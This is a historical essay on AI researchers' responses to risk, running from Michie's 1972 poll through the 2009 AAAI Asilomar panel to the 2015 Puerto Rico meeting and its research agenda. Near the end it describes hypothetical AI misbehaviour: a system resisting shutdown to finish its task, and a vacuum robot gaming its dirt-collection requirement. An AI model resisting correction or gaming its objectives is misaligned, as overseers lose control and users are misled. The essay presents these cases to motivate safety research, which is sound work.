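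Powell calls the group's claim that it was too early to speculate "disingenuous", because its members speculated freely about what AI would achieve. That seems a little harsh on McCarthy, who was right that no machine of the time could take control of anyone. But his argument doesn't cover the whole list, since governments could use computers to watch their citizens without human-level AI. Michie himself wrote the following year that the backbone of the city networks would develop out of conventional computing anyway.

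Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour warned him that the others showed "rather little support". He then tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai, but could not get enough money or participants. Those invited included a historian and a Labour politician.

### Asking the field what it expected

At the villa, Michie had handed out a questionnaire about the future of AI. Later in 1972, he used it to poll a larger group, and he reported the results in *Nature*. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) described the respondents as 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence.

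The poll asked when a computer would show adult human-level intelligence. By Muehlhauser's calculation, 27% of respondents expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that (the figures are rounded). Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that these answers were not especially optimistic for a field with a reputation for wild predictions. The 50 years ended in 2022, and the respondents who expected it to take longer were the most accurate.

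Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many people skipped the question or how he had chosen the 67, so the result is only a rough guide to opinion in the field. Most respondents also expected success in AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life, so they evidently did not see the risk as a reason to stop.

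*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), the other survey of the period, looked at particular products. Firschein, Fischler and their colleagues, who worked at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, presented the study at that year's IJCAI conference. They listed products that AI might lead to, then ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The experts estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale, and judged whether its uses were possible and desirable.

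Firschein and colleagues wrote that machines were still far from the complexity of human thought, but that understanding their effects was becoming more important as their influence grew. Powell quotes the paper as finding a "strong mood of optimism". The paper also printed a table of dates for human-level AI, which, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, appears to contain the same data as Michie's poll. The two publications therefore don't provide independent evidence about those dates.

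The 1973 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave three sessions to funding, applications and impact. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), a commentary in a newsletter for AI researchers, welcomed this as a "timely burst of attention". The attention did not last, and Muehlhauser could find no further expert survey on the timing of human-level AI until 2005.

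### Weizenbaum's case for leaving some things alone

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted researchers to refuse certain work. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing what people typed as questions. People confided in it even though it understood nothing, and some psychiatrists thought a better version could treat patients. These reactions disturbed Weizenbaum, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

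Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) makes two separate arguments. The first is that a computer could never fully understand people, because it would not have lived a human life. The second is that there are things computers ought not to do even if they could. John McCarthy had once asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because a person on trial deserves to be judged by another human being, however accurate the machine.

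Weizenbaum described two kinds of project that researchers should avoid. One would put a computer in a role that calls for respect, understanding and love between people, such as psychotherapy. The other would have irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. His main example of the second kind was automatic speech recognition, then a subject of military-funded research, which he thought would make it much easier for governments to listen to telephone calls.

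McCarthy's review, *An Unreasonable Book*, called Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* "moralistic and incoherent". McCarthy argued that a computer psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people, though computer science could not yet produce one that did. He also thought that moralising that was both vehement and vague invited abuse by people in authority. Michie accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy" and defended reason and the growth of knowledge as, on balance, forces for good.

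The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. In 1974 Berg and colleagues had named two types of experiment, so a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was on the list. A rule against replacing "love" is much harder for a laboratory director to apply. But Weizenbaum's objection to speech recognition was specific and concerned a project already under way. A committee could have discussed whether to continue it, or on what conditions. Weizenbaum relied instead on each researcher's conscience, so if one researcher refused the work, others could still do it.

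Powell notes that Weizenbaum and his critics had more in common than the reviews suggest. Michie had circulated one of Weizenbaum's papers for the 1972 meeting, and both men worried about programs that nobody could understand.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

The most organised dissent of the 1980s was about weapons. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of discussions in 1981 among computer scientists in and around Stanford and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Its members included Terry Winograd, whose program for understanding English was one of the best-known achievements of AI.

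In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on advanced computing and AI. It was to produce a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

In CPSR's assessment of the plan, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman argued that AI systems tend to fail in situations their designers have not anticipated, and that war is full of such situations. They also argued that realistic testing was impossible and that the prospect of a technical solution would give people a false sense of security. Wiener had made a related point in 1960, when he wrote that real push-button war would probably wipe out humanity before it provided enough experience to program a machine.

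CPSR made a similar argument against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. It argued that the software would have to work the first time it was used in a real attack.

This was a practical argument based on technical expertise, without speculation about superhuman machines. Researchers who acted on it had to oppose one of their field's main funders. DARPA went ahead with Strategic Computing, which wound down in the early 1990s after mixed technical results. CPSR informed a public debate but could not make laboratories turn down contracts. It later worked more on privacy and civil liberties, and dissolved in 2013.

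### Proposals for professional standards

Meanwhile, AI had become a business, with companies buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of these systems was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and another 500 in development.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, and Richard Clutterbuck thought that poor commercial AI products could harm customers and the field's reputation. In *Raising the Standards of AI Products*, a paper for the 1985 IJCAI conference, they asked AI researchers to consider professional standards that would improve these products. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Handbook of Professionalism* (1988), Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex called on people who built AI systems to see themselves as professionals, with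 duties to the public as well as to their employers.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Rosenberg, 1988) surveyed how people might misuse expert systems, image processing, robots and programs that understood language.

No AI society seems to have adopted either proposal as a binding standard at the time. Both were more modest than Weizenbaum's, since neither required anyone to abandon a line of research. But a binding standard would have needed a body to write it and a penalty for ignoring it, and AAAI could not stop companies from hiring whomever they liked.

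### From software agents to the singularity

By the 1990s, the older worry about superhuman machines had reached people outside the AI conferences. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge called this the "singularity" and drew on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

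Vinge doubted that restraint would work. He argued that even if every government understood the threat and feared it, the advantages of better automation were so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else developed it first. If he was right, no moratorium could hold, and researchers could at best influence how the change happened. He hoped that they would put more effort into using computers to amplify human intelligence.

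In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, a paper for AAAI's 1994 conference, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington wrote about software agents that carry out tasks on a user's computer. An agent told to free up disk space could follow that instruction exactly and still delete irreplaceable files that had no backup.

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of instruction to keep an agent from making unwanted changes. A "don't disturb" condition would forbid the agent to make certain facts untrue, such as the fact that a particular file exists. A "restore" condition would let the agent change something as long as it undid the change by the end. The agent would check its plan against these conditions before acting, and look for another plan if it found a violation.

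Weld and Etzioni's paper still required someone to list the conditions, and it left open how to define harm in general or how an agent should weigh harm against its goal. They wrote it mainly to get other researchers to work on these questions, and warned that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe. A few researchers responded, including Diana Gordon, who published work on checking that agents still behave safely after they learn. She later joined Etzioni, under the name Diana Spears, on AAAI's first panel on long-term futures.

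Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the proposal that came closest to the biologists' moratorium. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in 2000, Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the technologies that were too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

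Joy cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as evidence that this was possible. He thought it would require inspections and a strong code of conduct for scientists and engineers, like the Hippocratic oath, that would oblige them to speak out about violations. Unlike Weizenbaum, Joy saw the need for enforcement. But he did not specify which AI projects should stop, and many of the projects he feared did not yet exist. In a well-known reply, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected that Joy had predicted how the technology would develop but left out how society would respond. Joy's essay was widely discussed, but no AI laboratory is known to have given up a line of research because of it.

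### Why these worries stayed at the margin

The usual explanation is that AI researchers had learned not to speculate about the future. In a chapter on ethics and safety in a report on AI research (AAAI, 2025), Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell describe the "winters" in which funding and interest fell after researchers had promised too much. Other computer scientists were suspicious of AI, and even many people who worked on machine learning avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and emphasised their statistics. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over the speculation.

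Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and concluded that hype about the field peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Talking to journalists could also cause researchers trouble. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, but people repeated the quotation for decades.

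A researcher who warned in 1985 that machines might take control would have sounded much like the people who had promised too much in 1965, because both had to assume that AI would eventually work extremely well. The norm against such predictions helped protect the field's credibility, but it also made it harder to discuss the consequences of success.

This explanation fits the neglect of Good and Vinge, whose arguments depended on machines that did not exist. It fits the 1972 meeting less well, since McCarthy already wanted to postpone policy before Lighthill's report appeared and the first AI winter began. It hardly explains what happened to CPSR, or to Bundy and Clutterbuck, who were writing about systems people were already building or selling. CPSR also accused the Pentagon of expecting too much from AI.

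Money and organisation probably mattered more in those cases. The biologists' funder, NIH, was willing to make their recommendations conditions of its grants. In American AI, the funder was often the military, whose projects were part of what the critics objected to. AI researchers also had no standing body to which they could send a proposal. Michie's efforts depended on one organiser and a foundation's hospitality, and when his colleagues lost interest, there was no organisation to continue the work.

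In 2008, AAAI's president commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to the instructions AAAI published, the panel was to examine concerns including Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. Its members were mostly sceptical of both.

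## The AI association's panel on long-term futures, 2008–2009

Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who commissioned the panel as AAAI's president, wanted to prepare the field for real-world use and answer public alarm about it. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) recalled that AI was beginning to reach practical applications when he took office. He chose "AI in the Open World" as his presidential theme because researchers had to build systems that worked reliably on real tasks and had a responsibility to understand those systems' effects on society.

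The alarm came mostly from people who did not work on AI. In his popular book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to superhuman machines, and a film with the same title was forthcoming. Singularity University began offering courses in the summer of 2009. In the New York Times story *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said he had sensed that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement or assessment". He compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven.

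Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel with Horvitz. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings about risk came from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. The biologists' worries in the early 1970s, by contrast, began with people who knew the experiments at first hand.

The terms of reference nevertheless went well beyond answering Kurzweil. AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that matched or surpassed people in various ways. It asked panellists to review concerns about loss of control, along with economic, legal and ethical effects, and to address the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxiety. It also asked them to consider whether research guidelines would be valuable and whether policies should constrain how autonomous systems behave. The panel never published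 any research guidelines, which would have brought AAAI close to what the biologists did in 1975.

### Who took part and how they worked

The panel had 25 members, counting the two chairs. They included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, a leading figure in machine learning; Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford; and Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist and philosopher at the University of Sussex. Oren Etzioni and Diana Spears, who had each worked in the 1990s on keeping software agents safe, also served on the panel.

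Nearly all the panel's members were computer scientists, although *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), an article for New Scientist, described the group as a mixture of AI scientists, roboticists, and ethical and legal scholars. One member, Edwina Rissland of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had long worked on AI and law. Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge and Bill Joy, whose writings had done much to provoke the debate, were not members.

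Horvitz and Selman divided the panel into three focus groups:

- David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", which dealt with the intelligence explosion and loss of control.
- Milind Tambe, of the University of Southern California, chaired "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing".
- David Waltz, of Columbia University, chaired "Ethical and Legal Challenges".

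According to Campbell, the panel began work in mid-2008 and continued for months by email and telephone. Its members then met in private at Asilomar, in the same conference centre that the biologists had used. The New York Times dated this meeting to 25 February 2009, but AAAI gives 21–22 February, as does its page *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* on Horvitz's website. AAAI's dates are almost certainly right, because they fell on a weekend, which is when Campbell wrote that the panel met.

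AAAI's photograph of the attendees shows 19 of the 25 members, and Etzioni is not among them. Asilomar 2009 was therefore much smaller than Asilomar 1975. It was also private, whereas the biologists had let reporters listen in 1975.

Some of them presented their conclusions to other researchers on 15 July, at the IJCAI conference in Pasadena, California. The programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), allotted them an hour. Horvitz and Selman moderated, and the six speakers were Mitchell, Rissland, Tambe, Waltz, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University and David Parkes of Harvard. McAllester, who chaired the group on control, was not listed as a speaker. In August the panel's two chairs published a short interim report.

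### Reassurance, and research on verifying machines

McAllester's group first considered what the public expected of AI. Its members thought science-fiction writers and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the many ordinary problems of putting AI to use. In AAAI's interim report, Horvitz and Selman recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control.

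According to Campbell, the speakers in Pasadena said the panel had agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle. Estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most members also accepted that a runaway chain of self-improving machines was theoretically possible, but doubted it would happen in the foreseeable future, because no existing project seemed likely to produce a system that could improve itself. Dietterich pointed out that much AI research aimed at systems that did one narrow thing well. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," he said.

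The group made two main recommendations. The first was that researchers tell the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to nearer problems that people could act on. The second was that they study further how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems, to reduce surprises.

Verifying a program means showing that it will stay within stated limits, whatever its inputs. Ordinary testing can't establish this, because it covers only the situations somebody thought to try. Engineers could watch a delivery robot make a thousand trips without hitting anyone and still not know what it would do on the next one. A proof would have to show that no sensor reading within a given range could make the robot drive fast near a person. Even then, the proof would hold only if its description of the robot's surroundings was accurate,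 and streets are hard to describe completely.

In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) recalled that the panel had reviewed methods that amounted to formal versions of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid his fictional robots to harm people. Weld and Etzioni's "don't disturb" conditions from 1994 were an early example of this approach. Horvitz thought that logical theorem proving, decision theory and program verification could all contribute. He also asked whether a machine could recognise that it did not know enough to act, and ask a person for help.

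This second recommendation would be useful to people who disagreed completely about an intelligence explosion. A hospital needs to know the limits of its software whether or not machines ever design their own successors. Horvitz wrote that progress on this would also be relevant to loss of control.

Some panellists also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" properly. They suggested distinguishing several kinds of accelerating intelligence and studying the likelihood and risks of each. Their proposal is in tension with the advice to reassure the public, since it implies that researchers did not yet have a clear account of what they considered unlikely.

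### Crime, privacy and handing over control

The second group's subject seems to have changed. Under its original title, the group was to study the nature and timing of disruptive advances, but Horvitz and Selman presented its findings as "shorter-term challenges". Their interim report contains no dates, although timing was part of the panel's assignment and the speakers had given a range of estimates in Pasadena a month earlier.

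The group's most striking concern was crime. Horvitz and Selman described malicious software that would learn about a person or organisation over a long period and then do something damaging, perhaps in secret. In an example Campbell gave from the panel, thieves could plant a virus on someone's smartphone to monitor text messages, email, voice calls, the diary and bank details. Once it had learned enough, the virus could impersonate the owner with little or no further guidance. Most researchers thought they could build such a virus themselves. "If we could do it, they could," said Mitchell, referring to organised crime.

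Hostile governments might do the same. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case of anyone using AI in this way, but still recommended research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence" that criminals were trying. This was sensible, because defences take time to build. The same reasoning would have supported early work on loss of control, where evidence was also missing and the possible harm was much larger. The panel applied that reasoning to loss of control only in part, through its advice on verification and some members' wish for clearer definitions.

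The panel was fairly hopeful about privacy. Companies were already using personal data to tailor their services, and researchers had found some ways to do this while revealing less about the individual. The panel wanted researchers to redouble those efforts.

The panel also asked for research on how people and machines share a task, especially how control passes from one to the other. Horvitz's 2014 memo cites China Airlines flight 006 as a troubling case from older automation. In 1985 one of this Boeing 747's engines lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot compensated as far as it could, which hid the problem until the captain had to deal with it. When he switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. As a remedy, the panel proposed giving machines ways to explain their reasoning, their goals and how uncertain they were.

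The New York Times reported that the researchers had discussed threats to jobs from self-driving cars, software assistants and household robots, and that they considered the concern legitimate. Horvitz and Selman did not mention employment in the interim report, although the terms of reference covered "socioeconomic" issues.

### Liability, weapons and machines that seem to care

Waltz's group considered systems that might one day make high-stakes decisions, or advise people on them, in areas such as medical treatment and the targeting of weapons. Members discussed whether existing law could assign liability when such a system caused harm that nobody had foreseen. If a doctor follows a program's advice and the patient is harmed, the fault might lie with the doctor, the hospital or the developer. Fault is harder to assign when the program has learned from data, because its developer may never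 have written the rule that led to the mistake.

The published findings contain very little about weapons. According to the New York Times, participants agreed that robots able to kill autonomously existed already or soon would. Horvitz and Selman mentioned targeting only as an example of a serious decision and proposed no limit on it. The 1975 meeting also set weapons aside, but Baltimore did so openly, in the first session.

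The group discussed what would follow if machines appeared to care about people but had no feelings. Horvitz had built such a system himself. It asked patients about their symptoms, and when a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician later told Horvitz that this was a great idea, adding, "I have no time for that." The question is difficult because, when doctors have no time for sympathy, some patients might well prefer a simulation to none, even if they would object to a machine that used the same manner to win their trust and sell them something.

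The panel recommended more research on all these issues and the involvement of ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. This was good advice, but it also effectively admitted that the panel lacked the right people to answer the questions itself.

### How far the panel resembled the biologists

Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also for its symbolism. Like the biologists who met there in 1975, they believed scientists had a responsibility to society, and they hoped to produce a report as crisp and as easy for the public to digest as the biologists' report. In his 2024 recollections, Horvitz mentioned only the symbolic reason.

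The two chairs wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had met urgently, during a moratorium, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. But more AI applications were now in use, people outside the research community could get advanced methods, and non-experts were increasingly interested in radical outcomes.

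Campbell also pointed out that recombinant DNA had no practical applications in 1975, whereas AI was already in use. Robots were vacuuming floors, one system helped lifeguards spot drowning swimmers, and a Microsoft system helped drivers avoid traffic. The biologists could hold back their experiments because the work was still confined to a few laboratories. AI researchers had no comparable point at which to stop, and they had little reason to want one, given the systems that people were using in 2009.

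The chairs' candid account explains why the panel asked for research instead of restrictions. The biologists' method of matching containment to risk required a list of experiments, whereas McAllester's group had only a possible future event, which some members thought was too poorly defined to study.

### A reassuring panel and an alarming headline

Most people learned about the panel from newspapers. The New York Times published its story on 25 July, before the interim report appeared. The story opened with a robot that could plug itself in, computer viruses that nobody could stop and drones that were close to being able to kill without human control. A caption under the robot's picture read, "Servant now, master later?" According to the story, the researchers were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control.

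In their report, Horvitz and Selman expressed "deep enthusiasm and optimism", expected great benefits in healthcare, education and transport, and called the remaining problems "rough edges". The report contained no discussion of limits on research.

The newspaper had grounds for its more cautious material, however. It reported that the scientists generally discounted superintelligence and thought machines like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, were a long way off. The panel's terms of reference included loss of control. The newspaper wrote that Horvitz was looking for ways to steer research away from "a technological catastrophe", such as conducting some of it in a high-security laboratory. This form of containment would have come almost directly from the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. The interim report contains nothing like it, and it's unclear whether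 the panel seriously considered the idea.

Mitchell's comments could also be read in more than one way. He had arrived "very optimistic about the future of A.I." and thinking that Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He said the meeting made him want to be more outspoken, especially about the vast amounts of data that others were collecting about people's lives. This is the clearest published evidence that the discussion changed a participant's mind, but he named privacy as his concern and did not say that he had come to expect an intelligence explosion.

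Paul Berg, who had led the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public early, before alarm and opposition became unshakable. He cited the debate over genetically modified foods, in which the two sides had become entrenched and talked past each other.

The panel's call for outreach only partly resembles this advice. Its members wanted to explain to people outside the field why they need not worry. Engaging the public in Berg's sense would presumably include hearing people's objections and perhaps changing something as a result. A private meeting of researchers was a poor way to begin that, even if its conclusions were sound.

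Other commentators mostly reacted to the headline. Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* found an ominous tone throughout, but also quoted the investor Chris Dixon, who said the AI researchers he knew were "embarrassed by the lack of progress". In his blog post *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) complained that the newspaper's article read a bit like bad science fiction, although many reasonable people had taken part in the meeting.

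AAAI was slow to correct the impression left by the newspaper story. After reading the story, a blogger who signs as JGF wrote that the meeting "doesn't sound terribly interesting". Two weeks later, AAAI posted the terms of reference on its home page. In an update to *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), JGF called the official mission more ambitious than the story had suggested and was impressed that AAAI was taking the subject seriously. The panel's findings would probably have disappointed JGF.

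### Did the panel have good reasons for its confidence?

Horvitz and Selman advised researchers to share the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" about radical outcomes, but did not give that rationale themselves. Their report gives no probability for an intelligence explosion, no period over which one was unlikely, and no answer to Good's argument about machines that design better machines. A sceptic could reply to Good that each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or that slow physical experiments would hold the process back. Panellists may well have discussed such replies at Asilomar, but nobody outside the room could assess them.

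The only reason made public, through the session in Pasadena, was that no project at the time looked capable of producing a self-improving machine. This supports a view about the next few years much more than one about the long term, which the panel was supposed to study.

The panel was also less united than its summary suggests. McAllester told Fortnow that the singularity could come in the next couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that a "chain reaction" would follow, in which a computer improved itself and then repeated the process. Fortnow disagreed because he believed people think in ways no computer can.

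*AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, collected more of McAllester's views. He had told a Pittsburgh newspaper that self-improving machines would create an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He also thought the early stages of general AI would be safe, and that researchers could use them to test ways of keeping later systems friendly. When asked about the interim report, he replied that many people had supported its wording, but he personally would not dismiss a chain reaction within a few decades.

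So the chair did not fully share the reassuring view that the group wanted researchers to spread. Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was sceptical overall and that some panellists wanted more research, but they gave no count and included no statement from the minority. Michie's 1972 poll had faults, but it showed roughly how many respondents took the risk seriously. Agreement among the other panellists is also fairly weak evidence, since nearly all of them came from the same field.

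The best defence of the panel is that AI was moving slowly. Earlier forecasts, including Good's, had failed badly, and exaggeration had lost the field funding and respect. Robots could barely see or hear. Thrun had led the team whose self-driving car won a desert race in 2005, and Selman later remarked that even this car "drove around 'blind'". There was no dangerous experiment to stop, and a public warning from AAAI could have looked like one more wild prediction.

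This is a good reason not to act urgently, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the danger was slight, because slow progress in one decade is a poor guide to the next few. The panel's own estimates for human-level AI started at 20 years, or about 2029. If even a few members thought that date realistic, the sensible message would have been that experts disagreed widely and had time to study the problem. About five years later, Selman reported that many AI researchers had changed their minds about the pace of progress.

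### The missing final report

The panel's final report almost certainly never appeared. The New York Times had reported that it would come out later in 2009. In August, Horvitz and Selman wrote that it "has not yet been issued", and this was still true when a book reprinted their interim text in 2012. As of 2026, AAAI's page on the panel has only the interim text, titled "Report from the Panel Chairs", the slides from Pasadena and a link to the newspaper story. Horvitz cited only that page when he looked back on the study in 2024.

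This left several parts of the brief unfinished. The panel published no answer on whether AI needed research guidelines, and AAAI's members had no proposal to adopt or reject. The biologists' 1975 statement had reached a funder that could turn it into rules, but the AI panel addressed its advice to researchers in general, and nobody was responsible for following it up. No project is known to have stopped or changed because of the advice.

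Horvitz concluded that a single meeting could not deal with so many questions. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme of studies to Stanford University, which accepted that June.

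## The Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings of 2015 and 2017

In January 2015 Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, told a meeting in Puerto Rico that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds since then. The panel had seen no great urgency, but five years later progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

The main reason Selman gave was that machines were starting to see and hear. For half a century, researchers had written programs that could plan, search and reason, but only from a description of the world that a person supplied. A program could work out how to clear a table once someone had told it what was on the table and where. If a machine could recognise the objects itself, that earlier work would become useful in an ordinary kitchen.

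Much of the improvement came from neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had moved on to other methods. The networks turned out to need several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and Selman acknowledged that the field had not foreseen this advance. The 2009 panel's only public argument had been that no existing project looked likely to produce a self-improving machine. That argument is weaker given that an old, unfashionable method had just transformed the field within five years.

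Selman gave no figures for how many researchers had changed their minds. The subject still provoked hostility. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that an American think tank had called the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, "fear-mongering luddites" for voicing concern about AI.

Selman also saw no agreement on what to do. The biologists of 1975 had faced an immediate risk from particular experiments, which containment did much to reduce. He thought AI researchers could probably agree on a ban on autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomy. He preferred to add safeguards to AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI module to monitor the main one.

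### A closed meeting in San Juan

Selman's audience had come to San Juan for "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference that ran from 2 to 5 January. The Future of Life Institute called the meeting. MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others had started the nonprofit in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. About 80 people came, according to the institute's review of 2015 (Conn, 2015).

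The university researchers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and two veterans of the 2009 panel, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich. Companies attended the meeting and helped run it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an eleven-member scientific committee, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google and all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before.

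Economists, law professors, philosophers and Musk came from outside the field. Vernor Vinge, whose idea of the singularity the 2009 panel had discussed in his absence, joined a panel on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. Other sessions covered jobs, the route to human-level AI, and the law. The organisers left more than two hours free each afternoon for small groups to talk on the beach.

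The organizers kept the press out and promised that nobody would share a participant's statements without permission, to "facilitate candid and constructive discussions". Researchers had some reason to want this protection. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), written by a guest at the institute's next meeting, repeats a speaker's story about a postdoc who hid his AI safety research from his professor and later learned that the professor was doing the same.

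But secrecy made the San Juan meeting harder to study. Reporters had sat through the 1975 meeting, so historians can say who disagreed with whom. The institute published many of the slides from San Juan, but outsiders have no comparable record of the discussion.

### An open letter and a research agenda

By the end of the conference, essentially everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It eventually collected more than 8,000 signatures. The letter was easy to sign because it did not ask anyone to stop or delay anything, but it did endorse a detailed list of problems to work on, which the participants had helped to draft. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the full list.

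Russell and colleagues avoided forecasting human-level AI. They argued that few researchers could be highly confident that the chance of achieving it was negligible, given how badly experts had predicted such things before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They wrote that even a small chance justified a modest amount of research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Sceptics and believers could both support the same programme on this basis. The argument would not justify a drastic measure such as a moratorium, and Russell and colleagues did not propose one.

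The technical part of the agenda had four headings:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets those requirements does not also do something unwanted.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping the ability to correct the system after it has started to operate.

The 2009 panel had recommended verification, and the paper explained why that was not enough. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". It guarantees nothing about the system's behaviour if φ is false in the real world, and it can mislead if the designer chose the wrong ψ. Suppose a designer requires a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible. The robot could repeatedly empty its container onto the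 floor and clean up the same dirt. A proof that it met the requirement would be correct, even though the robot would not keep the floor clean as its owner wanted.

Control was similarly difficult, because a system trying to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. Russell and colleagues proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would let people shut them down or change their goals. By 2017 some researchers favoured making a system uncertain about what people want. It might then accept being switched off, because the person doing so probably knew better than the system what people wanted. According to Slate Star Codex, the technical people at Asilomar thought this was possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning, the method of training systems by reward, from the ground up.

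### Musk's ten million dollars

At the end of the San Juan meeting, Musk announced a $10 million donation to pay for the research. The institute received nearly 300 applications, and on 1 July 2015 it announced that 37 teams would share $7 million. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, also contributed.

The 2009 panel had recommended research without addressing anyone in particular, but this time the recommendations came with funding, and researchers had to report back. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists talks by grant winners on how machines might learn human values, verification, systems that can safely modify themselves, and governance. One of the speakers was Dietterich, who had said in 2009 that the singularity was perhaps not the field's biggest worry.

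Some of the winners would probably have worked on similar questions anyway. Three of them, Russell, Selman and Francesca Rossi, had also been on the committee that organised the San Juan meeting. They were well qualified, but their success shows how few people were involved. The grants are still the clearest practical result of either meeting, because they made AI safety something an academic could openly be paid to study.

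### The weapons letter at IJCAI

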